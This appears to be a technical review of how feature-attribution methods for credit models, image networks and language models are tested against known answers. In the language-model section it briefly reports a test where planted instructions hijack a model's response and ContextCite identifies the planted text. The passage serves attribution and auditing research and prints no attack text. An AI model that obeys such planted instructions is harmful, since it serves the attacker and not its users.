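In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested how much correlation matters in data resembling those used for credit risk. They generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, where the target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted four types of model, from linear regression to a neural network, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature and measures the loss of accuracy. They repeated this 500 times and compared the rankings with the true weights.

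With independent features, the rank correlations were close to 1. With mildly correlated features (median absolute correlation of about 0.20), most median rank correlations fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative rank correlations. Features in the true top three often dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that attribution methods are unreliable under realistic conditions. Their experiment compared attributions with the weights that generated the data, not with what each fitted model had learned, so it does not establish how much of the error came from the attributions. If a model put weight on a correlated substitute, even a perfectly faithful explanation of that model would get a low score. The results are strong evidence against using attributions to learn what drives defaults in the world, but weaker evidence against using them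 to audit what a lender's model does. The true relationship was linear, so interactions in the data cannot have caused the errors.

### Remedies and their costs

Several methods can handle correlated inputs, but their results differ widely. The table shows the results of applying five of them to the linear lending model, which uses postcode and ignores unemployment. Each figure is a share of the variance in applicants' scores.

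| Method | Postcode | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Swap each feature independently | 20.8% | 0% |
| Total index, keeping the correlation | 2.0% | 0% |
| Shapley effect | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| Causal, if unemployment causes defaults | 2.0% | 18.8% |
| Causal, if defaults cause unemployment | 20.8% | 0% |

Swapping inputs independently correctly shows that the model uses postcode and ignores unemployment, but it relies on unrealistic applicants. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe the same trade-off in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, for a Shapley-based measure of how much each feature improves a model's predictions. As with SHAP, inferring missing features from the known ones can credit features that the model never uses. Drawing the missing features independently reflects more closely how the model works but reveals less about the information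 each feature carries.

**Grouping** avoids the problem by treating postcode and unemployment as one input, which accounts for 20.8% of the variance. Iooss and Prieur object that an analyst may need an index for each individual input. An auditor would need one if the law treated the two features differently. Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting explanations for groups, but they warn that finding meaningful groups among many correlated features can be a research project in itself.

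Iooss and Prieur describe full and independent versions of both the first-order and total indices. These four indices separate what an input contributes through its correlations from what it contributes on its own. If both versions of the total index are zero, the analyst can leave the input out. Unemployment would not meet this condition even though the model ignores it, because its full index includes the effect of postcode. Computing the indices requires the inputs' joint distribution, or at least their rank correlations.

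**Shapley effects** are never negative and always add up to 100%, even when inputs are correlated. In *On Shapley Value for Measuring Importance of Dependent Inputs*, Owen and Prieur (2017) recommend them partly because variance decompositions are problematic for correlated inputs. But the 9.4% for unemployment would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the model uses it.

Shapley effects also take a lot of computation. *Computing Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis* (2021) reduced the computation for k inputs from k! · k to 2^k. For ten inputs, that is from about 36 million to 1,024, but the calculation is still infeasible for the 121 regions of an image. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* approximates the effects by sampling. Iooss and Prieur reduce the number of model runs by fitting a fast emulator. Saves, Palar and colleagues warn in *Surrogate Modeling and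 Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) that analyzing an emulator can explain the emulator instead of the original system, since two equally accurate emulators may work differently.

**Causal methods** need a graph of which features cause which. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that credits each feature only with variation it did not inherit from its causes. The Shapley version of this method gives the same equal split as Owen's formula when inputs are independent, but the answer depends on the graph when they are correlated. The last two rows of the table use the other version, which considers features in causal order. There, reversing one arrow moves nearly all the credit from one feature to the other.

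Saha and colleagues tested their causal method on a network trained on the COMPAS criminal-justice data. They set the features that each method ranked as unimportant to zero and measured how much the output changed. The total change was 0.52 for their method, 0.65 for SmoothGrad and 0.85 for SHAP, where lower is better. The test sets features to zero without adjusting the correlated ones, so it shares the problem the method is meant to solve. The method also assumes that the graph includes every common cause of the features, which would be hard for a lender to establish.

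Independent swaps are the best way to test the claim that the model ignores a feature, even though they create unrealistic applicants, because the claim is about the model itself. If a swap changes the score, the auditor should check whether the effect also appears among realistic applicants before saying it matters in practice.

### One prediction or the whole population

Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) point out that the Shapley value can explain one decision, when it divides a prediction, or measure importance across a dataset, when it divides variance. Saves and colleagues likewise treat SHAP and Sobol indices as complementary.

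In the lender's model with the interaction, postcode contributes 1.0 of the refused applicant's score of 1.7, or 59%, but its Shapley effect across all applicants is 28%. An auditor investigating the refusal should use the 59% figure, and one comparing features across the lender's whole business should use the 28% figure.

Choosing the right scale does not guarantee a good explanation. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel) finds that SHAP and LIME can fail to identify locally important features even when features are independent and the calculations are exact. One reason is that SHAP averages over other people's feature values. If postcode affected a model's output only for heavily indebted applicants, SHAP could still give postcode a nonzero attribution for someone with little debt, even though changing that person's postcode would not change the output.

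## Tests with a known answer

A known-answer test applies a method to a case where the researcher already knows the correct result. Sensitivity analysts routinely test estimators this way before they trust them on a real model. This is harder for attributions because researchers disagree about what the correct attribution would be. A method can pass one test and fail another solely because the two tests assume different correct answers.

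### How sensitivity analysts test an estimator

The simplest test functions have indices that anyone can work out by hand. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) describes the widely used G function, which multiplies one term for each input, with every input uniform between 0 and 1:

$$G(X)=\prod_j g_j,\qquad g_j=\frac{|4X_j-2|+a_j}{1+a_j}$$

Each term averages 1 and has a variance of $1/\big(3(1+a_j)^2\big)$, so a larger constant $a_j$ makes an input less important. With two inputs and constants of 0 and 9, the first-order indices are 98.7% and 1.0%, and the interaction accounts for the other 0.3%.

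An estimator can do well on one function and badly on another, so Becker (2020) drew test functions at random. Becker's generator, called a metafunction, combines simple curves into functions that resemble real models. Becker used it to compare ten methods on problems with up to 100 inputs and 1,000 model runs. Puy and colleagues extended it for their comparison of eight total-index formulas:

1. Give each input one of ten curves, such as a straight line, a cubic, a wave, a jump or no effect at all.
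2. Multiply the curves together for 30–50% of the possible pairs of inputs and 10–30% of the possible triples.
3. Draw a random weight for every term, in such a way that a few terms are large and most are small.

Over about 18,000 simulations, the median correlation between estimated and true rankings was about 0.9 for the four best formulas, 0.35 for the next three and 0.2 for the worst. The weaker formulas sometimes reversed the true order.

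Random functions don't come with exact indices, so Puy and colleagues estimated the "true" values from a larger sample using Jansen's formula, which was also one of the eight they were testing. The choice between scoring the whole ranking and scoring mainly the top of it explained 20–30% of the variance in the results. Researchers still test estimators on random functions. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) tests a new one on 500 random functions with ten inputs each.

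### Randomizing the model's weights

An attribution should, at a minimum, depend on the model. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by randomizing a network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output end, and comparing saliency maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

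The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomization tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU unit, failed because its maps barely changed no matter how much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed. SmoothGrad's maps, like the plain gradient's, changed substantially when the labels were random.

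An attribution map can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. Suppose a network applies one 3-by-3 filter across an image, passes the results through ReLU units and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a plain area but changes at an edge, so the map traces the edges of objects even if the filter is random.

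Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounds the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for a trained network might highlight it, and so might a map for a random network. They designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and one network classified the digit while another classified the shape. In another, each image paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in the examples they show, and its maps differed from those of a random network.

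Their evidence is a set of maps they judged by eye, but it does show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. The method is still unsuitable for an auditor working with ordinary photographs, because if a trained network and a random one give the same map for a photograph, the map is no evidence of what the trained network learned. The problem may also be limited to a few methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave backpropagation unmodified were sensitive to random weights.

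Passing proves very little. A program that used the network's weights as a random seed and returned pure noise would pass both tests.

### Removing the top-ranked pixels

Deletion tests compare an attribution with the effect of removing features. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, define the deletion score as the average class score S while the top-ranked pixels disappear one after another:

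$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac1L\sum_{k=1}^{L}S\big(x\text{ without its top }k\text{ pixels}\big)$$

As in the earlier tests, a low deletion score is good, and so is a high insertion score.

Testers cannot leave pixels out of a network's input, so they have to replace them with, for example, gray or random noise. The resulting image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the class score might fall for that reason alone. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels to limit this problem. They also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that the replacement value and the order of removal greatly influence the test's scores. In Gevaert and colleagues' own comparison on eight datasets, different tests seemed to measure different properties, and results on one dataset did not necessarily hold on another.

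Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a remedy in the 2018 paper that described SmoothGrad-squared. Their test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average color, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the removed pixels were important, accuracy should fall sharply. They first checked the test on artificial data where only 4 of 16 features carried information. When they retrained the model, accuracy fell only after they removed useful features, but without retraining it fell even when they removed useless ones.

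After Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random from ImageNet photographs, a network retrained on the altered images still classified 63.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.7% for the originals. Removing the pixels that the raw gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than random removal did. Plain SmoothGrad was no better than a single gradient, and sometimes worse. Removing the pixels that SmoothGrad-squared or VarGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy clearly more than random removal, probably in part because gradients of opposite sign do not cancel in either method.

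Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because they think it measures how informative the pixels are rather than how much the original network relied on them. The lending example with correlated features supports this view. Setting postcode to its average for everyone removes 20.8% of the variance in the linear model's scores, but if the lender retrains without postcode, unemployment takes its place and the lost variance falls to 2.0%. An attribution that correctly gave postcode a large score would look wrong after retraining. The mask can also leak information, because a gray patch in the shape of a bird still shows that the image contained a bird.

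The two kinds of test give different results for SmoothGrad. In the deletion tests by Fel and colleagues, which did not retrain the networks, SmoothGrad beat a random order on all four networks. ROAR is therefore good evidence that SmoothGrad-squared finds pixels whose removal would lower a newly trained network's accuracy, but weak evidence that plain SmoothGrad misdescribes the network being audited.

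### Features that help without carrying information

Some features improve a model even though they are unrelated to what it predicts. Suppose a lender wants to estimate financial strain from two figures, an applicant's card spending last month and the national average for that month:

$$\text{spending}=\text{strain}+\text{season},\qquad \text{national}=\text{season}$$

Strain and season are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The best model subtracts national spending from spending, which recovers strain exactly. National spending alone is no help in predicting strain, but a linear model without it would explain only half of the variance in strain. Statisticians call this kind of feature a suppressor, because it removes noise from another feature.

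The model's gradient is (1, −1), so the two features rank equally by magnitude. Wilming, Haufe and colleagues (2022) treat this as an error in *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables*. They propose that a feature can be important only if it has a statistical association with the target. They generated linear data in which every association was known in advance, then tested LIME, SHAP and several methods designed for neural networks. Most failed to distinguish suppressors from informative features. In 2023 the group derived formulas for a two-feature problem and showed that most of the methods they studied give a suppressor a nonzero score when the noise in the features is correlated.

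Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) reject this definition for explanations of a model. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, they count a feature as important if it influences the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned a sensible relationship. The gradient is right under that definition, since changing the national figure by one unit changes the output by one unit.

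A method that satisfied Wilming's group could mislead an auditor. For example, scoring each feature by its covariance with the output gives suppressors a score of zero. Here spending scores 1 and national spending scores 0, even though the model uses the national figure. If the suppressor were postcode, an auditor who took the zero to mean that the model ignores it would miss that the lender was changing people's scores according to where they live. Wilming's group objects to a different claim, that a high score identifies something that predicts default in the world.

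### Synthetic climate data with exact attributions

The dispute disappears for functions that add up a separate effect for each input. If $F(x)=\sum_i F_i(x_i)$, the contribution of input i compared with a baseline x′ is $F_i(x_i)-F_i(x'_i)$. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) describes how the same group used such functions in a 2021 benchmark modeled on climate prediction. The group trained a network to reproduce a known function of synthetic climate maps, then compared attributions for the network with the exact contributions.

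The 2022 study extends the approach to networks that recognize shapes. Each image contains circular and square frames, and the network decides which kind covers more pixels. After training on 450,000 images, the network was right more than 99% of the time. Compared with a blank image, every circle pixel should count toward "circles", every square pixel should count against it, and the background should have no effect. The table shows how closely each method's map matched this pattern in the examples Mamalakis and colleagues examined.

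| Method | Correlation with the exact map |
|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, combined rules | 0.8–0.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5–0.6 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| Relevance propagation, positive contributions only | 0.1–0.2 |

Relevance propagation divides the network's output among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. The version that counts only positive contributions produced smooth maps but gave circles and squares the same sign. It was the worst method in the table, and an auditor who chose the method with the cleanest maps would have chosen it.

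Mamalakis and colleagues did not score SmoothGrad against the exact map, because it measures the effect of a small change rather than a contribution. Its maps are still worrying, because in one image averaging largely removed a correct distinction. The raw gradient was mostly positive on the squares and mostly negative on the circle, as it should have been, while the SmoothGrad map was mostly negative.

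However, the exact map describes the function, which the network only approximates. Every pixel was either 0 or 1 during training, so the network never learned how to respond to values in between. Gradients and integrated gradients depend on those responses. Some of the gap between 0.6 and 1 may therefore arise because the attributions correctly describe a network whose slopes differ from the function's.

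A second experiment subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that all its predictions stayed the same. Deep SHAP's map hardly changed, but integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave the bodies of the frames no credit. A blank image in the new units has the value −1 everywhere, and using it as the baseline for integrated gradients restores the original map. An auditor should therefore record what the baseline represents as well as its numerical value.

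The next test used a real problem, counting atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) in climate simulations. The network was almost twice as deep and only 62% accurate. The maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were too noisy to interpret, and without an exact answer there was no way to tell whether the methods or the network were at fault.

### Planted shortcuts

Auditors often look for shortcuts, which are features that a model relies on but should not. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for planting shortcuts in text classifiers. The researcher adds known words to the training data, confirms that the trained model uses them, and checks whether an attribution ranks them near the top. The confirmation step matters because a model may ignore a planted shortcut.

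This shows whether a method can find a shortcut when the tester knows where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the harder case, in which the auditor does not know what the shortcut is. They trained image networks, including some that read X-rays, on data containing an artifact such as a text tag, a stripe or a background blur. They also trained normal networks for comparison, and measured three things:

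- whether the explanation highlights the artifact when the image contains it;
- whether the affected network's explanations look unusual on clean images, which might alert an auditor who has never seen the artifact;
- whether a normal network's explanations also highlight the artifact, which would be a false alarm.

The methods were ineffective at revealing unknown shortcuts, especially the blur. That makes sense, because a saliency map can highlight a tag in the corner but cannot show that sharpness matters. The methods also raised false alarms by highlighting artifacts that the normal network did not use.

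The newsgroup classifier from the LIME paper was an easier case, because anyone could see that the top words had nothing to do with religion. Maps that show no obvious artifact are weak evidence that a model has no shortcuts. If a map does highlight an artifact, the auditor still needs to test whether the model relies on it, by adding it to other images or removing it and checking whether the predictions change.

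### When an attribution is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on every complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

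The theorem is about what happens when one feature moves within a range around its current value. Take any two behaviors over that range, such as a rising score and a falling one, and let an auditor use the attribution to decide which of them the model has. Let the specificity be the auditor's lowest chance of being right over all models with the first behavior, and let the sensitivity be the lowest chance over all models with the second. Then

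$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin also achieves 1.

Two models with a single feature, postcode, show why. In the first, the score is 0.4 times the postcode value. In the second, the score rises from 0 at a postcode value of 0 to 1.0 at 1.5, then falls by 0.4 per unit. Both models score an applicant with a postcode value of 2 at 0.8 and the average applicant, whose value is 0, at 0. Completeness therefore requires an attribution of 0.8 in both when the average applicant is the baseline. But if the applicant moves to a slightly worse area, with a value of 2.5, the score rises to 1.0 in the first model and falls to 0.6 in the second. The general proof also works by bending the function outside the range until the attribution reaches any desired number.

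The theorem assumes that the baseline has some probability outside the range, which is nearly always true when the baseline is the training data. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes functions that show the chosen behavior inside the range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks satisfy the second condition unless they are very small. Linear models such as scorecards don't satisfy it, and SHAP and integrated gradients give the right answer for them.

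Auditors do not always ask about nearby values, which limits the theorem's reach. When an auditor asks what would happen if the applicant had the average postcode, the range has to include the baseline, so the first assumption fails. In the example, that change lowers the score by 0.8 in both models, which matches the attribution. The theorem is therefore a serious objection to using SHAP to advise an applicant on which small change would help, but it does not count against claims that compare an applicant with the baseline, although interactions can still make those claims wrong.

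Another possible reply is that the theorem describes the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable for networks trained on real data. The first of two answers from Bilodeau and colleagues is a result for random curves of the form $ax^n-x$, where the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. The stated conditions don't quite guarantee this, since direct calculation with n = 2 and a single baseline value of 0.87 gives an error rate of about 1%. The result does hold if the baseline values average zero.

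Their experiments are a stronger answer. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then tested how well each attribution method predicted whether increasing the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method performed close to chance, but the features were single pixels. An auditor would more likely ask about a region, which the experiment did not test.

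Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. Suppose a score can change by at most 0.01 when a feature changes by 0.01, and the auditor wants to detect any change of 0.01 or more in the score as the feature increases by up to 0.05. If there is such a change, the score must differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of that range. Testing 11 random values in the range would then reveal a difference with 91% probability. The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and the paper's example with ten features needs about 20,000.

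*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for correlated features, with a proof checked by the computer program Lean. No ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it orders every pair of features. For example, no single order of postcode and unemployment fits both lending models, because the models divide their weight differently between the two. A ranking can be faithful and stable here only if it leaves the two features unranked.

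### Benchmarks from 2026

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues get the correct answers from the trained model. They start with FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images that Hesse and colleagues published in 2023, and turn the birds into silhouettes. Removing a wing and recording the change in the model's output gives the wing's true importance. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered images are not a new kind of input for the network. The researchers also convert the silhouettes' outlines into time series and build a separate tabular problem with three features.

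The table shows how much each attribution overlapped with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. A dash means the combination was not tested.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |

The gradient's near-perfect tabular score follows from the design. Each feature has 101 levels between 0 and 1, and the benchmark defines its importance as the change in output when the feature drops by one level. That is almost the definition of a gradient. The labels depend on whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

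$$0.5\sin\frac{\pi x_1}{2}+0.25\sin\frac{\pi x_2}{2}+0.125\sin\frac{\pi x_3}{2}$$

At (0.9, 0.2, 0.2), the sum is 0.61. A small decrease in $x_2$ lowers it most, accounting for 55% of the combined effect of small decreases in all three features. Relative to a baseline of zero, though, $x_1$ contributes 81% of the sum and $x_2$ only 13%. Integrated gradients measures contributions relative to the baseline, so the benchmark penalizes it for not measuring the effect of small decreases.

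The silhouette results depend on the measure. LIME had the lowest overlap but the best score on a test of whether a method separates important pixels from others. It scored 0.93, while the gradient scored 0.50, the same as guessing. LIME first divides the image into regions, which separates the bird from the background but does not identify the part that matters.

A second benchmark has a similar problem. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) introduces an attribution method and tests it on artificial data with 20 features and three classes. For its nonlinear problems, the correct answer is the gradient of the true scoring function multiplied by the input, which favors methods that use the same multiplication. Even in the linear problem, the labels do not determine the correct attributions. Adding the same amount to a feature's weight for all three classes changes no label, so a network could predict every label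 correctly with class scores that differ from the supposedly correct ones.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) made known edits to 100 texts and checked whether SHAP could identify which internal features of a language model each edit had affected. For insertions, SHAP ranked an affected feature above a random one 79% of the time. For removals, it did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The known answers were imperfect, since only 70% of insertions and 77% of removals moved the model's output in the expected direction.

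These results are mostly consistent with the older ones. Bilodeau and colleagues had already found that local methods such as the gradient do better on tabular data than on images. The results of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues fit that pattern, though the reservation about their tabular test still applies. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did not test any noise-averaging method, so their results neither confirm nor overturn the advantage that Hooker and colleagues found for SmoothGrad-squared.

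### From a toy case to a deployed model

Failures on simple tests usually carry over to deployed models better than successes do. If a method gives credit to an unused feature in a three-feature model, an auditor has no reason to trust its nonzero scores in a model with 300. Success may depend on conditions that the deployed model does not meet. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues could remove a wing cleanly because they had trained the network on birds without wings, but a lender's model was probably never trained on applicants without an income. In the Bank of England staff experiment, even mild correlation between features made most rankings much less accurate. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard synthetic tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications, not a replacement.

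Gevaert and colleagues recommend benchmarking methods separately for each use. An auditor with access to the lender's training process could go further by planting shortcuts in copies of the real model, drawing them at random from a wide family as Becker draws test functions. If a method found the shortcut in all 20 of these copies, the auditor could be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of shortcuts from that family. The auditor would also need copies without a shortcut, to measure false alarms, and the person reading the attributions should not know which copies those are. The 86% figure would not apply to kinds of shortcut left out of the family, such as a blur if the family contained only tags and stripes.

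## Attributions for language models and agents

An attribution for a language model scores pieces of text instead of columns in a table. The features might be words, sentences, retrieved documents or the results of tool calls made by an agent, which is a language model that acts through software tools. The model's output is a written answer or an action.

### What changes with text

If the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads an application file and writes a decision, removing one word can change the meaning of the rest. For example, removing "not" from "The applicant has not missed a payment" turns a point in the applicant's favor into one against them. Ordinary text has many such interactions, while the lending formula had at most one.

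SmoothGrad is also poorly suited to text, because an auditor can't add Gaussian noise to a word. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the auditor could add noise to those numbers. But the noisy embedding usually matches no token, so the averaged gradient describes the model's response to files that no applicant could submit.

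A language model's output is usually random too, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. The same file can therefore produce two different decisions. This randomness comes from the model itself, in addition to any from the explanation method, as in SHAP and SmoothGrad.

### Removing passages at random

ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced, works by removing parts of the text:

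1. Generate a response from the full text, and divide the text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make at least 32 altered copies of the text, keeping each source with probability ½.
3. For each copy, calculate the probability p that the model would write the original response, and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear model to the log-odds using LASSO, a form of regression that sets many small weights to zero. The remaining weights are the attribution.

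This is similar to LIME without the closeness weights. Step 3 scores a fixed response instead of generating a new one, so randomness in generation adds no noise to the attribution. However, the auditor needs access to token probabilities, which a commercial provider may not supply.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text with 98 sentences, because only two sentences had much effect. Removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98 runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They measured how much the response's probability fell after they removed the top-ranked sentences, and how well the sentence scores predicted the effects of new random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat gradients, text similarity and attention weights, which measure how strongly the model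 links each token to earlier ones. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama but poorly on Phi, so a good result on one model may not carry over to another.

ContextCite was also tested on text containing planted instructions that hijacked the model's response. It ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. The correct attribution is known in this test, but it is also easy to find because a successful attack largely determines the response.

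Each fit covers only one response, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out, so an auditor needs new runs for every decision. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation by running a smaller model in place of the audited one, which makes the attributions somewhat less accurate.

When sources repeat each other, random removal has an advantage over removing one source at a time. Suppose two documents in the file each report a high default rate in the applicant's area, and the model refuses if either one is present. Removing one alone doesn't change the refusal, so both score zero, and an auditor might conclude that the area played no part. Random removal gives each document a weight of 0.5, on a scale where refusal is 1 and acceptance is 0.

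### The link to Sobol indices

A linear fit can still miss interactions. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model scores how positive the sentence is, and its score depends on which of two words remain (these scores are invented):

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 2 |
| "never" only | −1 |
| "fails" only | −1 |
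| neither | 0 |

SHAP gives "never" and "fails" +1 each, even though adding "fails" to the sentence when "never" is missing lowers the score by 1. Kang and colleagues found that methods that score one word at a time give both words positive scores in this sentence.

Their alternative is to expand the model's output in a Fourier series over masks. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the mask keeps feature i and 0 if it hides it. Then

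$$f(m)=\sum_{u}F(u)\,(-1)^{\sum_{i\in u}m_i}$$

where u runs over every set of features and F(u) is a coefficient. If the masks keep each feature independently with probability ½, this is the Sobol–Hoeffding decomposition. The term for u depends only on the features in u. It also averages to zero over any one of them, because it is positive for one state of that feature and equally negative for the other. Only one decomposition has these properties. The sign squared is always 1, so each term's variance is $F(u)^2$, and the indices are

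$$S_i=\frac{F(\{i\})^2}{V},\qquad T_i=\frac{\sum_{u\ni i}F(u)^2}{V},\qquad V=\sum_{u\neq\emptyset}F(u)^2$$

In the example, the coefficient is −0.5 for each word and 1 for the pair, so V is 1.5. Each word has a first-order index of 17% and a total index of 83%, and the interaction accounts for 67% of the variance.

The same algebra explains what ContextCite estimates. A feature with only two states always has a linear main effect, so a linear fit captures every main effect and no interactions. Without the LASSO penalty, the fit's weight for feature i approaches $-2F(\{i\})$, so the squared weight divided by 4V is the feature's first-order index. The first-order indices sum to R², the share of variance that the fit explains, which is only a third here. An auditor can measure R² on new masks, and a low value suggests that the weights leave out much of the variance.

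The probability of keeping a feature matters as much here as the noise level does in SmoothGrad. If the masks keep each word with probability 0.95 instead of ½, the interaction's share falls from 67% to about 5%, because the masks rarely hide both words. The linear weights rise from 1 to 2.8, close to the change of 3 that results from removing either word alone. An auditor interested in small edits to a file should therefore hide few words. This may partly explain why Fel and colleagues got better results on film reviews when their masks removed 5% of the words instead of half.

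### Finding interactions among hundreds of words

A 100-word input contains about 79 million sets of one to five words, too many to test separately. SPEX assumes that only a few of them matter. It chooses masks so that many Fourier coefficients add up to a much smaller number of totals. If a total contains only one large coefficient, shifting the masks changes its sign in a way that reveals which words are involved. SPEX uses an error-correcting code to identify those words from the sign changes despite noise. It then subtracts that coefficient from the other totals and repeats the search.

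*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so 1,000 features need about 1.5 times as many. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's outputs for new masks up to 20% better than methods that ignore interactions between features. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, its top three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

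Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to examine a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They altered the trolley problem, a well-known ethical puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two uses of "trolley", while SPEX found a four-way interaction between them and the words "pulling" and "lever". That is consistent with the model answering the familiar version of the puzzle. An auditor could test this by rewriting the question without those words.

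ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a large interaction matters, the smaller ones inside it usually do too. On two tasks, more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one feature from an important interaction were also important. Decision trees learn this structure easily, so ProxySPEX fits a collection of trees to the outputs for random masks, converts the trees into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest, of which about 200 were enough. With the same number of masks, ProxySPEX was roughly 15–25% more accurate than LASSO, while SPEX often did no better than LASSO. When few runs are possible, a plain linear fit such as LASSO may therefore be a better choice than SPEX.

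Butler and colleagues also cite a result that SHAP's R² can be negative on these tasks, meaning that it predicts worse than a constant. In the example, SHAP's scores must add up from the fully masked text, so they predict 0, 1, 1 and 2 where the true scores are 0, −1, −1 and 2, which gives an R² of −33%. SHAP mispredicts the scores of the partly masked sentences, but it still correctly divides the difference between the full and fully masked sentences.

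All these methods depend on sparsity, meaning that most interactions are close to zero. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also observed sparsity in language models, and Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail without it. A good average fit doesn't guarantee that an explanation holds for the complete file, which is what the auditor is asking about, because the masks hide about half the text.

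### When the same input gives different outputs

Some auditors can see only the text a model writes, not its probabilities. They have to score each generated answer, for example by its similarity to the original, and the scores vary between runs. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) studies how this variation affects Shapley values.

Randomness in the model's output can break the rule that the scores add up to the total change in output. With two features, a and b, the calculation uses the output for a alone twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the model returns 0.7 the first time and 0.5 the second, the two no longer cancel, and the scores miss the correct total by 0.1. Saving the first answer and reusing it (caching) restores the rule and reduces the number of runs. But it hides the randomness, since a second audit with a new cache could give different scores.

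Naudot and colleagues say that all their methods still give zero to a feature that contributes nothing. This is true only if the measured outputs are the same with and without the feature, which is rare when outputs are random. If a model ignores one of four features and each output score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the unused feature's Shapley value has a standard deviation of about 0.06, with or without caching. An auditor could mistake this random variation for a small effect. Averaging 100 scores for each of the 16 subsets of features before caching reduces the standard deviation to 0.006, but requires 1,600 runs.

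A small test with GPT-4.1-mini used lists of 4 to 10 medical symptoms. The cached scores stayed closest to the uncached Shapley values, while removing one symptom at a time gave less consistent results. The uncached values were also random, so the test cannot show which method was most accurate.

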